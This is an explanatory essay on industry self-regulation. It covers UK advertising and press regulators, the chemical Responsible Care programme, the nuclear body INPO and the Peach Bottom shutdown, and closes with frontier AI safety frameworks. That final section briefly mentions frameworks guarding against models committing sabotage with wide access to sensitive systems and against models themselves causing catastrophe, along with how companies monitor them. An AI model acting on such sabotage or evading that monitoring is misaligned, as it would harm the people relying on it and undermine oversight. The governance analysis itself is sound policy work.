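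The ASA has sanctions that do not need a court. It lists persistent offenders on its website, buys advertisements that warn their likely followers about them, and can ask platforms to act. But it must take these steps one account at a time, and platforms, unlike broadcasters with commercials, do not check every post before it appears.

Alcohol advertising shows how much results can vary under the same Council and backstop. In early 2025 the ASA collected nearly 6,000 paid online advertisements for alcoholic drinks and related products, and 96% appeared to comply with the alcohol rules. Alcohol companies have compliance staff and much to fear from new legislation. Even so, the ASA found potential problems in 48% of the alcohol-free drink advertisements it assessed, often because they did not state the alcohol content clearly.

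### How the Press Complaints Commission lost Northern & Shell

Newspapers and magazines set up the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in 1991, after a government committee warned them that a statutory system would follow if self-regulation failed again. Ten of its 17 members came from outside the press. It could require a newspaper to publish a critical ruling but could not impose a fine. A separate industry body, the Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF), collected the publishers' subscriptions.

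On January 11, 2011, PressBoF (2011) announced that it was excluding the titles owned by Northern & Shell, including the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Star* and *OK!* magazine. Richard Desmond's company had stopped paying, for the second time since 2008. The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) did not collect the money, but its *PCC statement on Northern & Shell's withdrawal from press self-regulatory system* accepted that a publisher that refused to pay "effectively withdraws from the PCC's formal jurisdiction".

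Expulsion punishes a firm only if it needs to be a member. A game publisher that loses access to ratings cannot get its games into most shops. Northern & Shell saved its subscription and could still print and sell all its titles, but its exclusion hurt people who wanted to complain about its newspapers. The PCC offered to help them word their complaints and direct them to the right department at the publisher, according to *Richard Desmond's titles excluded from PCC regulation following unpaid levy*.

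In a letter to PressBoF nine days after the announcement, the Press Complaints Commission (PCC, 2011) warned that a long absence was likely to compromise both how it ran the system and how others saw it. An opinion piece on the media law blog Inforrm (2011) pointed out that the five titles regularly broke the code. It also noted that PressBoF's chairman, Lord Black, was a former director of the PCC and now an executive at the Telegraph newspaper group.

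### Phone hacking and the limits of a lay majority

The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) lost its remaining credibility over phone hacking. Journalists at the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, had been illegally listening to people's voicemail messages. In 2007 a court jailed the paper's royal editor and a private investigator, and the publisher said nobody else was involved. When *The Guardian* reported in 2009 that the hacking was much more widespread, the PCC investigated and said it had found no new evidence that others at the paper had taken part.

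In July 2011 *The Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl, Milly Dowler. The *News of the World* closed within days, and the PCC withdrew its 2009 findings. Basha (2023) notes in *Protecting public interest journalism* that criminal and civil cases revealed the extent of the wrongdoing.

The PCC's lay majority did not help it investigate phone hacking, because the PCC could not compel a newspaper to hand over documents or answer questions and had to rely largely on what the publisher told it. Hacking was also a crime, so the police could have acted as a backstop for this conduct, but for years they did not follow up much of the evidence they had seized. They did, however, have the power to reopen the investigation, and eventually used it.

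### What Leveson recommended

The government asked a judge, Sir Brian Leveson, to investigate the press. His report of November 2012 concluded that the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) had handled complaints but had never really been a regulator. He proposed that the industry set up a new body. An independent panel would appoint its board, most of whose members would be independent of the press and none of whom would be serving editors or members of Parliament. The body could investigate on its own initiative and fine a publisher up to 1% of its turnover, with a maximum of £1m.

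Leveson also thought the new system could not work unless all the large publishers belonged to it. He did not want to force them to join, so he looked for ways to make membership worthwhile. One was a cheap arbitration service that would settle claims for libel or invasion of privacy without a court case. A publisher outside the system would face greater legal costs. A public body would check whether the regulator was independent and effective, but would have no say over what newspapers printed.

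In October 2013 the government put that check into a Royal Charter (a formal document issued in the monarch's name) instead of an ordinary statute. The charter created the Press Recognition Panel, which can approve a press regulator that meets the required standards. To protect the panel from ministers, the charter requires a two-thirds majority in both houses of Parliament for any change to its terms.

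### The price of staying outside

Parliament used section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 to give newspapers an incentive to join a recognised regulator. In English courts, the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. Out-Law News' *'Leveson 2' scrapped and media case cost laws to be repealed* explains that under section 40, a newspaper that belonged to a recognised regulator would generally not have to pay its opponent's costs even if it lost, while one that had not joined could have to pay those costs even if it won. Judges could depart from this if the regulator's arbitration service could not have dealt with the claim or if another result was fairer.

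A hypothetical libel case in which each side spends £200,000 on lawyers shows how strong the incentive would have been. The figures below are the legal costs a newspaper could expect to pay, excluding damages and assuming that a winner normally recovers all its costs.

| Rule on costs | Newspaper has a 50% chance of winning | Newspaper has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | £200,000 | £40,000 |
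| Section 40, newspaper in a recognised regulator | £100,000 | £20,000 |
| Section 40, newspaper outside | £400,000 | £400,000 |

A publisher that faced ten evenly balanced cases a year would save £3m by joining, which is three times the largest fine Leveson proposed. Section 40 worked through private lawsuits and gave no public authority the power to punish a breach of the press code, so it was not a statutory backstop in the strict sense. It also applied only to claims such as libel and invasion of privacy. If a newspaper published something false about an ethnic group and no individual could sue, Section 40 would not have added to its risk.

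The section could not affect anyone until ministers brought it into force and the panel recognised a regulator. The panel recognised Impress, a regulator used mainly by small and local publishers, in October 2016. Ministers then held a consultation instead of bringing the section into force, and in March 2018 the culture secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that the government would repeal it. Section 50 of the *Media Act 2024* (2024) removed it on July 24, 2024. By then publishers had seen every government decline to use the section for 11 years, so it had probably stopped influencing them long before.

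The Media Act left in place some related sections of the 2013 Act, which allow courts to award extra damages against publishers outside a recognised regulator. Claimants have to prove that the publisher showed outrageous disregard for their rights, so few cases are likely to qualify.

### The case against a press statute

Publishers objected to section 40 on principle. Lord (Guy) Black, who had chaired PressBoF, called it the first attempt since 1695, when press licensing lapsed in England, to "hold a gun to the head of the free, independent press". The News Media Association's *Media Bill* (2024) also called for repeal on behalf of publishers of some 900 titles. Black and the association both had an obvious financial interest, but that does not invalidate their argument.

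The table above supports them on one important point. Section 40 would have burdened an outsider most when its reporting was accurate and defensible, adding £360,000 to its expected costs in a case it would probably win, compared with £200,000 in an evenly balanced one. A rich person could have brought a hopeless claim against a local newspaper and still expected it to pay both sides' lawyers. An editor might have dropped the story or settled rather than take that risk. *Media Bill supporting documents* gives a possible "chilling effect on the freedom of the press" as the government's reason for repealing Section 40.

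Newspapers also differ from advertisers because they investigate the people who would write and enforce the law. An ASA ruling on a broadband advertisement has no effect on an election. Politicians who could influence a press regulator, even if only through its appointments or the terms of its recognition, would have a reason to do so before a damaging story appeared. The charter's two-thirds rule reduces this danger, but a later Parliament could create a new system by ordinary statute.

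Supporters of section 40 replied that any group of publishers could avoid the penalty by setting up its own regulator and having the panel recognise it. They could also point to television news, which still broadcasts investigations of ministers although Ofcom regulates it by statute. These are reasonable replies to the claim that any legal involvement ends press freedom, but not to the objection that a newspaper could win a case and still have to pay. A better incentive might have limited the penalty to cases the newspaper lost.

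### The powers IPSO has not used

In September 2014 most large publishers replaced the PCC with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO). To prevent another sudden departure, they signed contracts binding them to it for several years. *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* stayed out and handle complaints themselves. HoldtheFrontPage reports that IPSO has refused to seek recognition under the Royal Charter, arguing that this would amount to state regulation.

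According to IPSO's *Press standards*, the regulator can fine a publisher up to £1m after a standards investigation, which examines the publisher's general conduct rather than a single article. It has never opened one. *Three years on… IPSO is ready to carry out first standards investigation* (Ponsford, 2017) reported that IPSO had appointed a panel of six independent and three industry members to conduct them. In June 2026, *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026) reported that IPSO had still never carried out a standards investigation or imposed a fine. Sparkes and Chivers are critics of IPSO, but its defenders agree with them on this point.

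One reason is the wording of the rules. Wragg (2019), in *The Times, IPSO and the mystery of the systematic breaches sanction*, observes that IPSO may begin an investigation only if it suspects breaches that are both "serious and systemic", although it had given the impression that either would be enough. A single terrible article therefore does not qualify, nor does a long series of minor errors. Wragg thinks IPSO's dependence on its members' consent also matters, because a fine could drive out the publisher that had to pay it and threaten IPSO's existence. Members' contracts make leaving harder in the short run, but they eventually come up for renewal.

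The *Jewish Chronicle*, a weekly newspaper, came closest to an IPSO investigation. After the paper's repeated breaches and several libel payments, people who had complained about its coverage asked for one. IPSO's board chose instead to monitor the paper and work with its staff. According to Press Gazette's account of an external review of IPSO, there had been a "marked reduction" in complaints about accuracy by June 2022, and the board ended its monitoring in February 2023. The reviewer, Sir Bill Jeffrey, acknowledged that critics took the case as proof that IPSO would never use what he called the "nuclear" option.

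Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid is consistent with both views. The newspaper's record improved under persuasion, though this may have been due to a new editor who took over during the period. But publishers have now seen more than 12 years without an escalation, and nobody knows what the board would have done if a different publisher had ignored IPSO's advice.

The Press Recognition Panel's *New report* (2024) is harsher. The panel's chair, Kathryn Cearns, said that publishers had captured IPSO and that it had no adequate way to deter bad conduct. The panel has a stake in the dispute, because its role remains small as long as IPSO refuses to apply for recognition. IPSO does rule against national newspapers and make them print corrections, which is a real sanction for editors who dislike admitting mistakes in public.

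### What the outside members changed

A majority of outside members is not enough to make a self-regulatory body strict. The PCC had ten outside members out of 17 but failed to uncover hacking. Outside members also hold a majority on the ASA's Council and on IPSO's board and complaints committee, and IPSO has never fined anyone.

Independent members probably contribute most to individual verdicts. An editor is less likely to excuse a rival's story as normal practice if most of the members have never worked for a newspaper. But neither IPSO nor the ASA publishes a comparison of how its independent and industry members vote, so the size of this effect is unknown. Independent members have less control over what happens after a verdict. At IPSO they work under rules that needed the publishers' agreement, and Sparkes and Chivers stress that newspaper editors write the code.

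That cannot fully explain IPSO's restraint, because the outside members had enough votes to try to open an investigation into the *Jewish Chronicle*. They may have believed that monitoring would work better, or worried about losing publishers. Under Sir Alan Moses, IPSO's first chairman, publishers agreed to simplify the rules on investigations and to let IPSO write its own guidance on fines. Moses presented this as proof that outsiders could win concessions from the press. Section 40 was still on the statute book at the time, so the publishers also had a political reason to look cooperative.

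Impress comes closest to a test of a more independent regulator. It met the charter's standards, which exclude serving editors from the board, and was still the only approved regulator according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP launches Call for Information* (2026). No large national newspaper group has joined it. Publishers disliked the charter and objected that much of Impress's money came from a charity linked to Max Mosley, a privacy campaigner who had successfully sued the *News of the World*. As long as publishers can stay out without any disadvantage, a stricter body risks having no major publishers to regulate.

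The ASA avoids that problem because its authority does not depend on membership. An advertiser that stops paying the levy remains subject to the code, and media companies can still refuse its advertisements. A newspaper owns its means of publication, so it has no equivalent gatekeeper. Retailers could in theory refuse to stock a title that defied IPSO, but that would amount to private censorship, and many people who want stricter press regulation would oppose it.

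Influencers are subject to the same Council and legal backstop as other non-broadcast advertisers, but nobody checks their posts in advance, and 43% of their advertisements in the ASA's random sample lacked an adequate label. This difference seems more important than Trading Standards, which hears about only a handful of cases and has mostly secured small fines. For large advertisers, the most important statutory power is Ofcom's power over broadcasters' licences, because it means broadcasters almost automatically refuse a banned commercial.

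## Chemical plants and nuclear plants

Britain's press regulators had majorities from outside the industry and still failed to discipline publishers. In the United States, nuclear power companies oversee their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), yet it has told one member company's directors that their top managers were to blame for a dangerous plant. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also relied on insiders, but for many years it put little pressure on its members. INPO and Responsible Care each began after a disaster damaged the reputation of a whole industry.

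### A code that nobody checked

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that Americans who lived more than a few miles from a chemical plant did not distinguish between companies. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

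In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on how much pollution a plant could emit. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each firm set its own target. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

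Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it limits how far competitors can punish one another. Expulsion might not have hurt much anyway. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that a firm can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without belonging to it.

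### Which firms belonged

Researchers can study Responsible Care unusually well because federal law makes chemical plants report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not their owners are members. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant would normally emit that year, given its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than this was dirty for its type. The adjustment matters because a fibre factory pollutes more than a plant that bottles industrial gases, however well it is run.

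Members were larger and better known than non-members. They worked in dirtier branches of the industry, and their plants were also dirtier than others of the same size and type. The coefficients King and Lenox published allow a rough estimate of how much each difference mattered.

| Type of firm | Approximate chance of membership in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Average on every measure | 3.2% |
| Dirtier than similar plants | 4.9% |
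| In a dirtier branch of the industry | 9.2% |
| Larger | 8.9% |

In each of the last three rows, the firm is one standard deviation above average on that row's measure and average on the rest. The averages cover 1990 to 1996, so the percentages are approximate. Poor pollution control raised the chance of membership by about half, while size and the branch of industry had much larger effects.

King and Lenox interpret the results as adverse selection. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well a firm controls its pollution, so they rely on its membership of a programme like Responsible Care. Membership is most valuable to dirty firms, which have more to fear from campaigners, lawsuits and inspectors. They can join without doing much, because nobody checks whether they improve. Dirty firms therefore join more often than clean ones, and membership becomes a less reliable sign of good performance,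 which eventually gives clean members a reason to leave.

The data fit the early stages better than the last one. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 polluted more for their type than firms that stayed out. But the firms that left were also relatively heavy polluters, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to protect their reputations.

The timing also weakens the idea that Responsible Care itself attracted most of the dirty firms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a later article, count 126 firms as participants in 1988, a year before the programme existed. These firms already belonged to the trade association, and the code came with membership. Firms that joined later are better evidence that the programme drew dirty firms in, but there were far fewer of them. The problem with most members was that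 the association gave its good name to firms already in it without requiring them to earn it.

### Whether members cut their pollution

Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the plants in the study fell by nearly 50% over the period, so the association could truthfully have claimed that pollution was falling sharply. But King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. When they allowed for permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test was weak because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

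King and Lenox's comparison of the years before and after the code is more informative. From 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about two. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have shifted the attention of campaigners and regulators to the firms outside it. However, they had only three years of data from before 1990, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms.

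A firm that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join Responsible Care for help or for cover, and its slow progress would make the code look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that influenced a firm's decision to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were examining. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change its emissions in Louisiana.

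By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of normal decline for the average member.

That estimate is less certain than it looks. The method fails if Dow's engineers use what they learn in New Jersey to cut pollution at plants in Louisiana, although statistical checks did not reveal a problem. The early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants, estimated that the effect on pollution per employee was between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. The published estimate for the same measure is a 15.1% increase, above that range, so the result depends a good deal on the sample and the model. It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not noticeably cut members' pollution than that it made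 pollution worse.

The early version also found that the programme's effect was worst at plants that had been relatively clean. The dirtiest plants may have benefited from pressure or advice within the association, while cleaner ones relaxed once the programme's name protected them. Economists call this second problem moral hazard, and keeping dirty firms out would not solve it.

Responsible Care has a better record on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and concluded that participation made accidents less likely. This is probably because an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions. In slides for the same project, they put the industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to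 $5 billion a year. A firm that learns from other members how to prevent explosions saves money, so it may follow that part of the code without any threat of punishment.

### The industry's reply and outside certification

When Lenox presented the pollution findings again in 2002, the industry's representative, Yosie, replied that a modern management system had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He added that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind.

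The summit's praise is not evidence about emissions. The rest of the reply is fair, since King and Lenox's data ended in 1996, but it defends a reformed programme more than the one they studied. Lenox agreed that the industry had become cleaner, and attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

From 2005, every member needed certification from an independent third party (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). King later wrote, citing a federal government report, that his research with Lenox had helped bring about reform (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

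Certification makes it harder for a firm to join and do nothing. Emissions could still stay the same, because an auditor can confirm that a plant has procedures for reducing pollution without finding that pollution has fallen. If members choose and pay their auditors, certification also creates the conflict of interest that affects payment card assessors. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes modelled on Responsible Care before 2002, and their figures are not evidence against the certified version.

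Researchers also disagree about voluntary environmental programmes in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found such programmes quite effective and others that found them ineffective or counterproductive. They place the studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger in the most pessimistic group.

### How INPO puts pressure on a utility

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. They understood that an accident at one utility would affect all the others, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC is the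 federal agency that licenses reactors and can fine their owners or order a shutdown.

INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant. Around 1990 it inspected a plant about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The teams apply broader and more demanding standards than the NRC's legal minimum. At the end of an inspection they present their findings to the utility's senior executives, and INPO gives the plant an overall rating, with 5 as the worst.

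Chief executives also have to attend a meeting where INPO discusses its plant evaluations with all of them. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units, but "less so" at two of its coal units. A chief executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face other chief executives who understand what the rating means and whose own companies could suffer from an accident there.

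The ratings can also affect what a utility pays for insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about insurance for frontier AI that uses nuclear power as an example, reports that INPO's inspections inform the underwriting and premiums of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own. By contrast, the government's own scheme under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on compensation for nuclear accidents, charged essentially flat rates, so careful operators got no discount.

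INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, but it can show its findings to the NRC. King and Lenox report that it had done so twice by the time they wrote. They also quote a 1997 article by Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO's dealings with the company are on the public record because of a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to a committee of the company's board on January 11, 1988. Austin, one of the company's senior executives, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988). The table is based mainly on Pate's letter and Austin's reply.

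| Date | What INPO or the NRC did | How the company responded |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO found that performance was declining and told the chief executive | It drew up an improvement programme in 1985 |
| December 1985 | INPO gave the plant its worst rating, 5 | Its managers reacted defensively when INPO presented the findings |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticised complacency and weak management | It prepared a second plan and put a new manager in charge |
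| October 1986 | INPO found some improvement and raised the rating to 4 | It reorganised its nuclear management at the end of the year |
| March 31, 1987 | The NRC ordered both reactors to shut down | It put most of the blame on the plant's operators |
| September 1987 | INPO lowered the rating to 5 again, and the NRC rejected the company's explanation | It announced another reorganisation |
| January 1988 | INPO wrote to the board | It accepted full responsibility and looked for a new nuclear chief from outside |

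The company kept producing plans in response to INPO, and one inspection found progress. But Pate's letter shows that INPO had identified the central problem, managers who would not confront poor work, more than two years before the shutdown. In January 1986 Pate told the chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". That April he met privately with the chief executive and the chief operating officer about an error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction.

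Six engineers from General Electric triggered the shutdown, not INPO's inspectors or fellow chief executives. The company had hired them to make the control room more professional. They complained to its managers about the operators' behaviour, and when nothing changed they went to the NRC. Operators had been asleep on duty. In later interviews, witnesses also described video games, rubber band fights and an occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep. INPO had noticed bad attitudes and poor supervision but apparently did not know how serious the misconduct was.

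The link to insurance had not been enough either. In November 1984 the company had agreed that INPO would send every evaluation to its insurer, NEIL, which required this as a condition of cover. NEIL should therefore have received the worst possible rating more than a year before the shutdown. It may have raised premiums in response, but if so, this did not change how the company ran the plant.

The shutdown lasted about two years. It cost the company about $250 million for modifications, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history but made up no more than 0.5% of the total. The lost electricity and the repairs were a much heavier penalty, and only the NRC could impose them.

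Even then, senior managers did not accept that they were part of the problem. In October 1987 the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. The company also refused to show INPO records of the internal investigation into sleeping operators, and gave way only after Pate insisted in a telephone call. The Press Complaints Commission had depended on publishers' cooperation in much the same way, but no regulator kept a newspaper closed while the Commission investigated.

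Pate then bypassed the chief executive and wrote to the company's directors in January 1988. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and said corporate management was responsible. The company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs, he wrote, but apparently nobody at headquarters. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the utilities that shared ownership of the plant and the NRC's chairman.

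This referral to a public authority came more than nine months after the authority had acted. Austin said in the covering letter that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues" but accepted that senior management had responded inadequately. By then the company had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organisation. Much of that hiring had probably begun before Pate wrote, since Austin's letter followed only 18 days later.

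The letter may have mainly affected the terms for reopening. It made it much harder for managers to tell the directors or the NRC that only the operators were at fault. In May 1988 the NRC's chairman told the Senate that the company had to make substantial changes at all levels before the plant could restart (Zech 1988). But the NRC had already rejected the company's explanation in September 1987, and might have insisted on these changes without INPO. The clearest influence on the owner was the prospect that its reactors would stay shut until it changed its management.

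### Secrecy and the NRC's share of the credit

INPO keeps its evaluations from the public. Utilities have more reason to speak frankly to inspectors if neither journalists nor opponents' lawyers will read the results. Secrecy also prevents local residents from learning that a plant has the worst rating, and outsiders from checking whether INPO treats its members consistently. Pate marked his Peach Bottom letter "private and confidential", and it is available because a copy went to a public agency.

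The GAO investigated whether INPO's evaluations were replacing the NRC's own inspections in 1991 and found no evidence that they were. NRC inspectors had to read the evaluations at the plant and check that the utility had reported every significant safety problem, but they could not take copies away or use the evaluations as grounds for regulatory action.

The GAO did find that INPO's work had replaced some of the NRC's public warnings. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to notify the industry of a safety problem because INPO had already done so. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so it withheld about 6% of those it would otherwise have published. Utilities still received these warnings from INPO, but the public did not. In 1982 the NRC had also cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

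The watchdog group POGO was much harsher. Its *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO was a critic of the industry, and the NRC did close Peach Bottom in 1987. Still, a regulator that steps back because an industry body seems to be working can weaken the threat that makes the body work.

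INPO's own effect on safety is also hard to measure. King and Lenox could compare chemical firms inside and outside Responsible Care, but every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when nearly all firms in an industry adopt a programme at the same time, researchers struggle to identify its effect. Three Mile Island also changed the NRC's behaviour and frightened the utilities, which makes INPO's effect harder to isolate.

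Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book on nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, bases its favourable account of INPO on well over 100 interviews. The interviews are good evidence of how INPO influenced people, but they cannot show how many accidents would have happened without it. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), even the industry's trade body, the NEI, attributes two decades of improvement not only to INPO but also to the utilities' safety culture, a strong independent NRC and the NRC's greater focus on risk.

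A change in the NRC's power could be a better test. Executive orders in 2025 gave the president's budget office oversight of the agency's rule-making and required faster licensing, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*. If utilities now fear the NRC less, INPO's inspectors may find it harder to get executives to act. Because serious accidents are so rare, the first signs of this would probably appear in inspection results, which INPO does not publish.

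### What the nuclear example offers AI companies

Several researchers have looked to nuclear power for ideas about governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on liability rules, compulsory insurance and systems for reporting accidents and near misses. RAND, a research organisation, draws on nuclear and chemical regulation to outline several ways to enforce security standards for AI, from government rules for high-risk developers to an industry consortium that certifies firms.

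In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) concentrate on what industries can do for themselves. They use accident statistics, regulatory documents and case histories to draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI safety because they use the companies' own expertise and need not burden firms excessively. They make two recommendations to national regulators and five to industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up.

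Their two examples come from industries in which a public agency can ground an airline or shut down a reactor. They are good evidence that voluntary programmes can add to regulation, but weaker evidence that they can replace it. Responsible Care comes closer to operating without legal backing, since a firm could neglect its code without breaking any law. Its early results on pollution were poor, but its better record on accidents suggests that, even without a regulator, AI companies might also share methods for preventing failures that would hurt their own business.

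King and Lenox give three reasons why INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not: the nuclear industry had fewer companies, regulation reduced competition between them, and the NRC could punish companies that did not cooperate. The frontier AI industry also has few companies. But a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not usually lose customers to another utility, whereas an AI company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to a competitor within weeks.

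## Frontier AI safety frameworks and the laws now behind them

AI companies set out their main promises about dangerous models in frontier AI safety frameworks. Each company describes which dangerous abilities it tests its strongest models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and for more than two years no American law required a company to follow one. California now has such a law, New York and Illinois have laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice with similar duties. But a legal duty to follow a framework achieves little if the company's promises are vague or easy to rewrite.

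### What the companies promise

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It lists four abilities that call for extra precautions, and for each one it separates Anthropic's own plans from what the company thinks every developer should do.

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present filters, access controls and security at least as strong | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams cannot use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe |
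| Replacing the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded teams |
| Sabotage by a model that has wide access to sensitive systems | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
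| Automating AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, and finish ambitious security projects | Make a strong argument that foreign states, company insiders and the models themselves cannot cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations it makes to the industry on the risks of basic weapons and sabotage. It makes no such forecast for automated research, and says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. Its commitments are therefore weakest for the ability it thinks could very quickly bring on all the other dangers.

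Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve a decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

Outside reviewers have a smaller role. Anthropic must commission a review if the trust asks for one, or if a model can automate AI research and the public version of its risk report leaves out important information. The trust approves the reviewers, who may publish their disagreements but cannot block a model. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not cover whether the outcome was safe.

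OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development, according to The Decoder. A group of OpenAI staff advises management on whether the safeguards are good enough, and management decides.

In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The extra monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI accepted this expense under a document it had written itself.

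But OpenAI was also rewriting the document as Astra approached the threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* had reported that the company disbanded the team responsible for these assessments in July, but OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company in this position is correcting a rule that doesn't work or loosening one that has become burdensome.

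Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar structure, with "critical capability levels" at which a model needs stronger security and a review before release. In the February 2025 version, the company warned that its use of the recommended protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

OpenAI has a similar clause: "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). To do so, OpenAI has to announce the change, conclude that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions prevent it from simply copying a careless rival, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. They would also let it adopt safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company in the market.

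### Pledges before the laws

AI companies developed these frameworks while also making a series of joint pledges. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and eight more joined that September, according to a White House fact sheet (2023). The pledges came with a mild threat of legislation, which the Biden administration announced at the same time that it would pursue, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Congress passed no such law.

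Academics later scored 16 companies on whether their public statements and actions matched the eight White House commitments. They broke the commitments into a detailed marking scheme and searched for public evidence on each point. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights, the numerical parameters needed to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

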